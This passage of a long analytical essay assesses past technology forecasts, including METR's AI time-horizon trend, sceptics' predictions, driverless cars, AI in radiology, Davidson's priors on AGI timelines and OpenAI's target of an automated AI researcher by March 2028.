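Reaching sixteen hours took four doublings, which happened in thirteen months at most. They would have taken 28 months on the long trend and sixteen on the recent one, so the delay ratios are about 0.5 and 0.8. The long trend was much too slow, while the recent one passes the 30% rule. Moore had faced the same problem with his data, and he solved it by working out what was causing the growth. METR's curve does not separate the causes, so it gave forecasters no reason to prefer the last year's rate to that of the previous five years.

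Later estimates of the doubling time still depend on the starting point. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days measured from 2024, but about 196 days measured from 2019. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The British government's AI Security Institute put the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 4.2 months. Most members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had expected that horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and Todd records that a model reached it in April.

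METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the strongest models. To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When a model completes nearly every task, the estimate depends on the few longest ones, and one more success or failure can move it by many hours. METR therefore reported only "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in March 2026, and considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable. These tasks can't show whether the horizon is still doubling as fast as before.

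A long horizon is also weak evidence that a model can do other kinds of work. METR's tasks have clear goals, and a program can usually check the result. A model with a sixteen-hour horizon can complete half of the sixteen-hour tasks of this kind, but it may be no use for two days of negotiating with suppliers.

### Sceptics' forecasts

Forecasts by sceptics of AI progress are harder to score than those by enthusiasts, because sceptics give dates less often. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that arrived the following year. Gary Marcus, an American psychologist and the best-known critic of language models, called this "pure fantasy". If even a modest share of OpenAI's claimed proofs survive checking, they will have shown Marcus to be wrong in little more than a year.

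His other forecasts have done better. At the start of 2025 he predicted that AGI would not arrive that year and that AI agents would remain unreliable outside narrow uses. The first prediction was right by any common definition of AGI. The second was at least closer to the truth than Altman's hope for the workforce, since Observer describes the commercial launch of agents that year as lacklustre except in research and programming.

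Some sceptical claims are too vague or too distant to score. The French AI researcher Yann LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, but he is judging a method and gives no date, so he could say the same after any test result. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has said AGI is about a decade away. In mid-2026 the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave 2050 as the date when an AI would outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. Events up to 2026 do not contradict either date, though the panel's record on mathematics and programming is a reason to suspect its date is too late.

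Marcus has also made claims that will be easier to check. In 2022 he predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do five things:

- follow the plot of a film and explain it
- answer questions about a novel reliably
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- convert any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

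The last of these already looks doubtful, since OpenAI released many of its 2026 proofs in a computer-checkable language, although converting *any* published proof is a higher standard. His kitchen prediction looks safest because it is the only one on the list that needs a body. In Alexander's 2023 grading, machines could write a history essay but still couldn't fold laundry.

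## Driverless cars and radiology: forecasts of AI in everyday use

Driverless cars and hospital AI programs have to handle situations that a benchmark doesn't include, and other people have to accept the results. Forecasters in the 2010s were partly right about what AI would be able to do in both settings. But driverless taxis spread years later than companies had promised, and the United States now has more radiologists than when a famous researcher said that training them should stop.

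### Driverless cars by 2020

By August 2012, Google's test cars had driven about 300,000 miles under computer control, with a person ready to take over. Over the next seven years, executives at several companies predicted when cars would no longer need that person.

| Made | Forecast | What happened | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars within five years (Sergey Brin, Google) | Waymo, as Google's project became, opened a service without drivers near Phoenix in October 2020 | 1.6 |
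| August 2016 | A driverless car in commercial ride-hailing in 2021 (Ford) | Ford closed its driverless venture in 2022 | At least 1.9 |
| November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in big cities in 2019 (General Motors) | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, on a small scale | 2.2, if scale is ignored |
| March 2018 | Up to 20,000 new cars in the next few years, enough for a million trips a day (Waymo) | Probably 90,000–130,000 trips a day in September 2026 | No exact date |
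| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 (Elon Musk, Tesla) | A few dozen cars in Austin in late 2025, with an employee on board for paying customers | Over 4 |

Brin's forecast does better on a generous reading, since Waymo began giving members of the public rides in 2017 with an employee at the wheel. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Rodney Brooks (2026), a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, reviews a longer list of executives' forecasts from 2017. He finds that none of the 18 due by 2025 has come true, even late. His verdict is strict because he doesn't count a car as driverless if people help it remotely.

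Cruise had the first regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors suspended the service, then closed it permanently in December 2024.

### Rare situations

A car that handles 99.9% of situations correctly and meets 1,000 a day will fail once a day on average, and will get through only 37% of days without a failure (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). But in a demonstration with fifty situations, the same car has a 95% chance of making no mistakes. An executive who had taken several perfect rides could easily think the car was nearly finished.

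To fail only once in about three years, the car would have to handle 99.9999% of situations correctly, and so fail a thousand times less often than at 99.9%. A fleet of 3,600 such cars would still have three or four failures every day. Engineers call the remaining problems the *long tail*, which is a huge number of situations, each so rare that a test car may never encounter it.

In November 2025, a delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet from a truck on the steep, narrow street outside Brooks's house in San Francisco, and the load stuck out into the road. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards the car until it backed away, and had to do this three times before it turned round. He suspects a human helper advised it. He thinks any human driver would have understood at once that the truck wasn't going to move.

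Rare situations can also affect many cars at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes ask staff to confirm that this is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer, and waiting cars blocked junctions. No one could have predicted this from a low average failure rate, which doesn't measure how many failures will happen together.

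### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo has nevertheless built a substantial service. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gives its total as 14 cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) gives 13 metropolitan areas and cites Bloomberg's fleet estimates for each, which add up to at least 3,600 cars. That is roughly double an estimate for August 2025 that Brooks cites. In October, Waymo announced almost 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

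The best figures on rides come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. San Francisco and Los Angeles have a little under 60% of Waymo's cars. If its cars elsewhere are equally busy, Waymo gives nearly 90,000 rides a day nationally. Herger's headline gives a figure of four million a month, with a question mark, or about 130,000 a day. Both figures are far below the million a day that Waymo had in mind in 2018. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which makes each paid ride more expensive.

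People still do some of the work of running driverless cars. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, describes three groups: agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who advise a car when its software can't determine what to do, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers have left open. Companies don't publish how often cars need remote advice, though Brooks says people believe it is every few miles. A commenter in calvinfo's forum thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard* objects that Waymo reported only about one "disengagement" per 10,000 miles in 2024. But a disengagement means that self-driving stopped during a test, while a car that receives remote advice continues to drive itself. Both figures could therefore be right, but neither measures how much labour a ride requires.

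The published safety record is good. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same areas and found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury. The study covered too few miles to show whether the cars prevent deaths, because American roads have only about one death per 80 million miles. Success on city streets also does not guarantee success elsewhere. According to Brooks, Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

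### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years. He added, "It might be 10 years", a period that has also now ended.

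Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would interpret scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the first, but the second also depended on hospitals, regulators and radiologists' other work.

The prediction about scans was partly right. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a free program from 2017 that could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By the end of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,451 medical devices that use AI, 1,104 of them for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs.

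The number of products is weak evidence that they outperform doctors. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96% of the devices on an earlier version of the list had come through a route that requires only equivalence to something already on sale. Mousa adds that most radiology models detect a single finding in one type of scan, and that their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply the test data. One model mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Developers usually leave blurred, badly angled and ambiguous images out of the training data, so the models, like driverless cars, have trouble with rare cases.

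Clinical trials are better evidence, and their results have improved. By 2010 computers were helping to read about 74% of American mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. Yet in a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics that adopted such software performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Newer AI did much better in Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening in which AI selected high-risk scans for a second reading. In results published in 2025, the AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. A follow-up in January 2026 found no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so the trial supports using AI for part of the work but did not test replacing radiologists.

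### A task and an occupation

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, also cites a shortage of 600 technologists in the San Francisco area as evidence, but technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton's advice was about radiologists.

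An occupation consists of many tasks, and automating one leaves the others. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals that found radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on other work, including supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching.

If AI took over all the interpretation and nothing else, each scan would need 64% as much of a radiologist's time as before. Provided the other work grew in proportion to the number of scans, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before once the number of scans had risen by 56% (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56). An increase of this size is quite possible. When hospitals switched from film to digital images, results came back sooner and doctors ordered more scans. Imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

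The 36% figure may be too low for radiologists today. One of Mousa's readers points out that many now work from home and do little except interpret images, so AI could replace more of their work. An ageing population and wider health insurance also increased demand for scans, and would have done so without AI.

Rules also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final interpretation, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, as saying the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". If he is right, the employment figures partly reflect these rules. The software's poor results at unfamiliar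 hospitals are a reason to doubt him, but the employment figures alone can't show whether he is right.

In May 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about timing but not direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects people and AI to interpret most scans together. The correction is reasonable, but it abandons the original advice, because hospitals still need new radiologists if AI only helps with images. The advice may also have done some harm, since the *New Republic* article reports that at least a few people its author knows chose other careers because of such predictions.

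### A sceptic's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and spaceflight, partly in response to what he considered hype. He has graded them every year since. In many of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year.

| Prediction | No earlier than | What happened | Brooks's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that go anywhere within part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | Eight years early, but people help the cars |
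| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 13 or 14 cities by September 2026 | Safe |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Safe, and far too optimistic |
| The next big thing in AI after deep learning | 2023 | Large language models, in 2023 | Correct |
| A laboratory robot that carries parcels from a van into a house | 2025 | None by mid-2026 | Too optimistic |

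A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. Someone who had predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every invention would have a perfect record so far. Brooks took some risk by choosing much nearer dates, and several events came even later than he expected.

Brooks's clearest error is the first one in the table. Most passengers would say that Waymo's service in San Francisco is what he thought was at least 14 years away, and it arrived in about half that time. He replies, correctly, that companies had promised cars that needed no human help, but in 2026 he relaxed this definition for his forecast about fifty cities, where he expected to be right either way. He also counts language models as the successor to deep learning, although he explains elsewhere in the scorecard that they are built from the same kind of networks. An independent grader might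 have been less generous on both points.

Brooks has been too cautious about growth as well. He did not foresee that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would go from 46 launches by 2018 to 582 by 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* (2024) reported his warning in January 2024 that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner", but it didn't come. In 2026 he expected Waymo to reach ten cities by the end of the year, and it had passed ten by September. To reach fifty in 2027, it would have to grow about 3.6-fold in a year, instead of the fivefold he had calculated. That is still unlikely, so he will probably be right that Waymo won't reach fifty.

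### Does software spread faster?

Driverless cars may be a poor guide to how quickly general-purpose AI will spread. Waymo has to buy, clean and charge every vehicle and satisfy regulators wherever it operates, while anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users within three years of its release, whereas Waymo took six years to expand from its first public driverless service to 14 cities. The leading AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than superforecasters expected.

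Radiology is a useful test of this argument because its AI needed hardly any new equipment. Nearly all American scans were already digital, and CheXNet could run on a single consumer graphics card. Yet only an estimated 48% of radiologists used any AI in 2024, and AuntMinnie's more recent article still gives a figure of roughly half. In a 2025 survey that Mousa cites, 19% of those who had begun trying or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

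General-purpose models could remove the need for a separate program for every finding, which is one obstacle for hospitals. They would not change who has to sign the report or who is liable for a mistake. AI has spread much faster where nobody has to sign and mistakes are easier to reverse. Machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, according to Mousa, and Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges.

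Even rapid adoption of AI has not yet had a large effect on employment or output, which is what most of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected. Gans is more confident that AI will not displace other workers because radiologists have done well. That seems too reassuring, because few other occupations have a rule that a licensed person must finish the job before anyone gets paid. Software developers are a better early test because they have no such rule.

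## How far past forecasts should count when judging claims about advanced AI

In 1960 Herbert Simon said that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. AI companies now make similar promises, and a common reply is that people have always said this and always been wrong. The reply justifies giving such promises little weight, but it is a poor reason to expect them to fail. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why.

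### What a false alarm proves

For an announcement that AGI is near, the rule is:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(announcement if AGI is near) ÷ P(announcement if it is not)

Suppose you give AGI within twenty years a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then hear a famous researcher announce that it will arrive by then. If researchers make such announcements equally often whether or not AGI is near, your estimate stays at 10%. If they make them twice as often when it is near, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%.

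Past failures show that researchers often announce that AGI is near when it is not. Suppose that at least one prominent researcher does this in 90% of the periods when AGI is not near. Even if someone always made such an announcement when AGI really was near, hearing one would multiply the odds by only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, and raise a prior estimate of 10% to about 11%. Such an announcement should therefore count for almost nothing.

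An announcement that AGI is near should lower your estimate only if researchers make such announcements less often when AGI really is near, and it is hard to see why they would. If a smoke alarm goes off every evening, its owner can't use it to tell whether the house is on fire, but the alarm is no reason to think the house is safe either.

How much a forecast should count also depends on who makes it. Muehlhauser found that the famous early dates came from a few prominent people, who might have sounded confident in any decade. The typical researcher's view has changed more. The median answer in Michie's 1972 survey was about 42 years, while the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2024 gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 18 years. The two surveys asked different questions, and small changes in wording can shift such dates by decades, so this is only weak evidence that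 AGI is closer, though it is better evidence than a company founder's bold promise.

Failed research is also evidence, regardless of what anyone predicted. Researchers have tried to build AGI since 1956 without success, so it is probably not easy.

### Seventy years without AGI

In his Open Philanthropy report *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated how much those years should count. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI became a research field, and received only a yearly note on how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost.

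The simplest method, Laplace's rule of succession, treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After *n* failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). This would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten. Davidson rejected these figures because ambitious research rarely succeeds so quickly. He replaced the 2 with 1/*p*, where *p* is the *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year:

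chance for the next year = 1 ÷ (1/*p* + *n*)

His central value for *p* was 1/300. After seventy years of failure, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/370, or 0.27%. The chance of ten more years of failure is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 369/379, so the chance of AGI within ten years is 2.6%.

| First-trial probability | Chance for the next year, after 70 failures | Chance within ten years |
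|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 0.83% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

With Davidson's central value of 1/300, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 0.33% to 0.27%. The drop is small because anyone who expected AGI to take centuries should hardly be surprised that it isn't finished. The 2.6% is low mainly because the starting value is low, so the long history of failure supports sceptics less than the choice of starting value does.

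Davidson based the 1/300 on four reference classes:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build.** He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because he had picked successes, he lowered his estimate to a 25% chance within a century, which gives 1/300. A more optimistic reading gave 1/50.
- **Other transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020.** A value above 1/100 would imply that an implausible number of them would soon arrive.
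- **Inventions that transformed work and society.** He counted only two in history, which suggested a value below 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians settle about one in 170 of the open ones each year.

He called all four arguments weak and thought any value from 1/1000 to 1/100 was reasonable. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of an explanation of the model went further, objecting that the method is useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" of AGI. But choosing 1/300 also amounts to saying that in 1956 there was an even chance of AGI within 299 years, which people can debate without imagining any trials.

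Epoch AI's explanation, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, but that was his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 when each calendar year counts as a trial. Using 4% as the first-trial probability would raise the ten-year chance from 2.6% to almost 10%.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people and computers than a year in 1960. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial: a 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers have done, and a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so a few years would contain many trials.

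| What counts as a trial | Central estimate of AGI by 2036, made in 2021 |
|---|---|
| One calendar year | 4% |
| 1% more research effort | 8% |
| 1% more computation | 15% |

Davidson combined the three, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%. He calculated that anyone who ruled out AGI before the end of 2025 should lower this to 4.6%. AGI did not arrive by then on any common definition, so 4.6% is the fairer figure to quote now.

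On the other hand, one of his inputs was much too cautious. His conservative case assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train. Altman's figure may have included other expenses, but spending had clearly grown faster than the conservative case allowed, which favours the higher estimates.

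The most serious objection to all three versions is that they ignore evidence of what AI can already do. Davidson's isolated reader would have received the same note in 2026 whether AI could barely play chess or had won a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. Davidson left out such evidence on purpose and offered his results only as a starting point. He also wrote that extending the trend works better where progress can be measured, as with the number of transistors on a chip.

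By Bayes' rule, AI's recent results would raise the chance of AGI within ten years from 2.6% to 50% only if they were about 37 times as likely when AGI is that close as when it isn't. If they are ten times as likely, the chance rises to 21%. A factor of ten seems defensible given the early results in mathematics, the rapid increase in the length of tasks AI can complete, and fast-growing revenue. A factor of 37 is harder to defend, because machines have done astonishing things before without AGI being near. Someone who had multiplied the odds by 37 when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 would have been badly wrong.

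A low estimate of AGI's likelihood also doesn't justify doing nothing. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with the emergencies that defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely those emergencies are.

### The choice of reference class

If an engineer in 2026 forecasts AGI for 2036, applying the delay ratios of earlier forecasts gives very different arrival dates.

| Reference class | Delay ratio | AGI would arrive |
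|---|---|---|
| Wartime machines: the first Colossus, and the atomic bomb as forecast in December 1942 | About 1 | About 2036 |
| Cost trends: a typical ten-year forecast for a technology that gets 10% cheaper a year | 0.6 or 1.4 | 2032 or 2040 |
| Early AI: Simon's forecast of 1960 | At least 3.3 | 2059 or later |
| Fusion: Bhabha's forecast of 1955, as *Time* reported it | At least 3.6 | 2062 or later |

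The wartime projects resemble today's AI companies in their funding, urgency and willingness to try several methods at once. But Flowers already knew that thousands of valves could work reliably, and the Manhattan Project had produced a chain reaction by December 1942. Nobody has an equivalent demonstration for AGI. Colossus and the Manhattan Project are also famous because they succeeded, and the reference class would have a lower success rate if it included the failed electronic unit for the bombe.

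Early AI seems the most natural comparison because the goal is the same. Forecasters in the 1960s typically assumed that modest success in a narrow task would quickly lead to general success, and that mistake is still easy to make. But Simon, Newell and Minsky made the same mistake about the same programs, so their failed forecasts are not independent and provide less evidence than their number suggests. In the 2020s, researchers mostly made the opposite error, predicting that AI would succeed on mathematics and other tests later than it did.

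Fusion is a fair comparison if AGI still needs a breakthrough that nobody can schedule. But it is a poor comparison economically, because AI companies, like chipmakers, can sell each product and use the revenue to develop the next.

The best statistics on past forecasts are for cost trends, and AI has comparable trends in computation, test scores and the length of tasks it can complete. However, a cost forecast predicts a point on the same curve that it extends. Nobody knows what test score or task length would amount to AGI, so a forecaster could extend either curve perfectly and still get the date of AGI wrong.

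Davidson gives each class some weight and changes the weights as evidence comes in. He explains this with the example of a red button. A coin toss has secretly decided whether the button is noisy, with an 80% chance of making a popping sound on each press, or quiet, with a 1% chance. You press once and hear nothing. Silence is 20% likely if the button is noisy and 99% likely if it is quiet, so the chance that you have the noisy button falls from 50% to 17%.

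Anyone who thought in 1956 that AGI would probably arrive within a few decades should have lost most of their confidence by now. Likewise, pessimists who expected machines to be unable to do difficult mathematics until the 2050s should have lost confidence in the reasoning behind that date.

### Clarke's case against the doubters

Arthur C. Clarke thought experts were wrong more often when they doubted a technology than when they believed in it. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), he described two ways they go wrong. A *failure of nerve* occurs when an expert has the relevant facts but won't accept the conclusion they support. His examples included the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued against practical flying machines shortly before the Wright brothers flew. A *failure of imagination* occurs when the decisive fact is still unknown and the expert doesn't allow for it. Clarke's examples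 of this included Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power before anyone had discovered fission.

Clarke chose doubters whom events had already refuted, so his examples can't show how often doubters are wrong. Doubters who proved right would not have suited his chapters. Norbert Wiener, for example, was right in 1947 that machine translation was premature, and General Electric's research director was right in 1951 that nuclear power would be expensive. Even Rutherford had limited his remark to the knowledge and methods of 1933.

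Clarke's argument is also about feasibility. He concluded that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. That may be good advice, but it doesn't apply to Wiener and the man from General Electric, who doubted only the timing or the cost. Most people who doubt that AGI will arrive by 2030 are making the same kind of claim, and Clarke's examples give little reason to think them wrong. Many of his own long-range predictions failed, which suggests that being bold does not make someone good at predicting when things will happen.

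### Multiplying ten steps

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) reached one of the lowest estimates by dividing progress to AGI into ten steps and assigning each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
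| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
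| All ten | 0.4% |

The forecast's target is very demanding. An AI that could do every office job but cost $100 an hour would not count, nor would one that lacked robot bodies. Removing all five disasters and delays at the end of the list raises the result only to 1.1%. Doubling the chance of faster learning to 80%, and raising the chances of cheap operation to 50% and chip production to 80%, gives about 4%.

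Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge a well-known weakness of long chains of conditions, which is that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number. Even if every step had a 90% chance, the product would be only 35%. They say such a calculation can be unfair if it overlooks alternative routes to the goal, or if its probabilities do not fully account for the success of earlier steps. They believe they avoided both mistakes.

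The atomic bomb shows why it is hard to estimate a technology's chances by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. In 1939 Fermi gave a chain reaction a 10% chance. If he had added five more steps, such as separating the uranium and making the bomb light enough for an aircraft, and given each a 50% chance, his estimate for the bomb would have been 0.3%. (The five steps and their probabilities are invented.) But once the chain reaction worked, the government had a strong reason to pay for several approaches to the remaining steps, which made them much more likely to succeed. If someone invented the algorithms for AGI, people would similarly have strong reasons to build chips and robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may not have allowed enough for this, although they did assume much faster construction than today's.

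Davidson considered an extreme case in which AGI requires solving three more independent problems, and researchers have failed at each since 1956. A simple model then gives a 0.8% chance of AGI by 2036. The estimate is the same if researchers started with a thousand such problems and have already solved 997. Most people would take those successes as a sign that the last three were solvable, but they don't affect the estimate because the model treats every problem as independent.

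The calculation is still useful as a list of what would have to happen, especially for claims that AI will soon do nearly all work, but it is much less convincing as a reason to put the chance at 0.4% instead of, say, 5%.

### Views of history and the speed of adoption

Disagreement on this scale may come mainly from questions that technical expertise does not settle. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the dispute between "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics" to three such questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technological progress follows over the long run.

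Some transformationalists have answered the last question by proposing a law of history. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams generalized from the growth of coal production to a "Law of Acceleration", and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that he was more certain that a technological "singularity" was coming than of how it would happen. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off, but argues that each is replaced by one that improves faster, so overall progress keeps accelerating.

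Adams's date has passed, and the rate of progress has not become infinite. His forecast is an extreme example of what can go wrong when someone measures one thing, in his case coal, and extends the curve to everything else.

Fisher and Severini explain well why people can draw opposite conclusions from the same test results. But knowing where a belief comes from does not show whether it is true, and evidence does affect part of the dispute. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys moved their forecast dates much earlier between 2022 and 2024, and so many of them probably did not change their philosophy of history in two years.

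In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish better AI methods from useful products, and both from widespread adoption, which they expect to take decades. Their main historical precedent is electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned buildings and reorganised work around them, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a large share of American adults had tried generative AI by 2024 but used it for only a small percentage of working hours.

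Driverless cars and AI in radiology support the view that advanced AI will spread slowly. One reply is that chatbots have spread much faster than either, though many users may ask them only a few questions a week. Another is that AI could help organisations make the kinds of changes that slowed electrification, but this is still mostly speculation.

A third reply is that an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals, insurers or regulators. If so, very capable systems could exist long before most firms adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of rapid adoption, but a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts of what one company will achieve internally.

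### OpenAI's target of March 2028

OpenAI made such a forecast in October 2025, when it set its "research intern" goal and also aimed for a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes Altman as calling it "plausible" that the company would have "a legitimate AI researcher" by then. The Information credits the prediction to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

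The wording has since varied. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 "we may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", with those systems working alongside the company's own researchers. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) returned to "an automated AI researcher", which would work under human supervision. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions.

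| Version | What would count as failure in March 2028 |
|---|---|
| AI does "a significant fraction" of the research | Hard to say, because OpenAI has not named a fraction |
| An automated researcher under human supervision | People still have to correct most long tasks |
| A system that sets its own research questions | People still choose the questions |

The June version is so weak that OpenAI may already have met it. By mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running AI agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. That figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved, but someone who wanted to declare success could cite it. Sarma and colleagues suggest a more useful threshold. They say planners should reconsider their longer timelines if AI substantially automates over 50% of AI research.

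The strongest version is a delivery forecast that also assumes feasibility, since nobody has shown that an AI can direct a long research programme. With a horizon of about 29 months, any date from roughly July 2027 to December 2028 would satisfy the 30% rule. Mullins's rules would exclude the June version because it contains the word "may".

OpenAI has good evidence that its agents can do the more routine parts of the job. They write code, monitor experiments and fix technical faults so well that one team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers. The untested part is deciding what to investigate and recognising which results matter. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output, and they needed frequent help with longer tasks. If METR's trend kept its recent pace, agents would reach month-long tasks before March 2028, but someone else sets the goals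 of those tasks.

OpenAI's position resembles that of the ACE project in 1946, when engineers understood valves but nobody had built the memory. OpenAI has one advantage, because its agents already do part of the job every day and each new model is another attempt at the rest. Todd's rule of thumb, that events take one to three times as long as company leaders expect, gives a range from March 2028 to early 2033. The later part of that range seems more likely for a system that chooses its own questions, although OpenAI will probably announce success by some weaker definition close to the original date.

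It will also grade the result unless somebody else does so first. Its measurements for the intern included an AI classifier's judgements of whether tasks had succeeded. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Those who score the forecasts should be independent of those organisations too.

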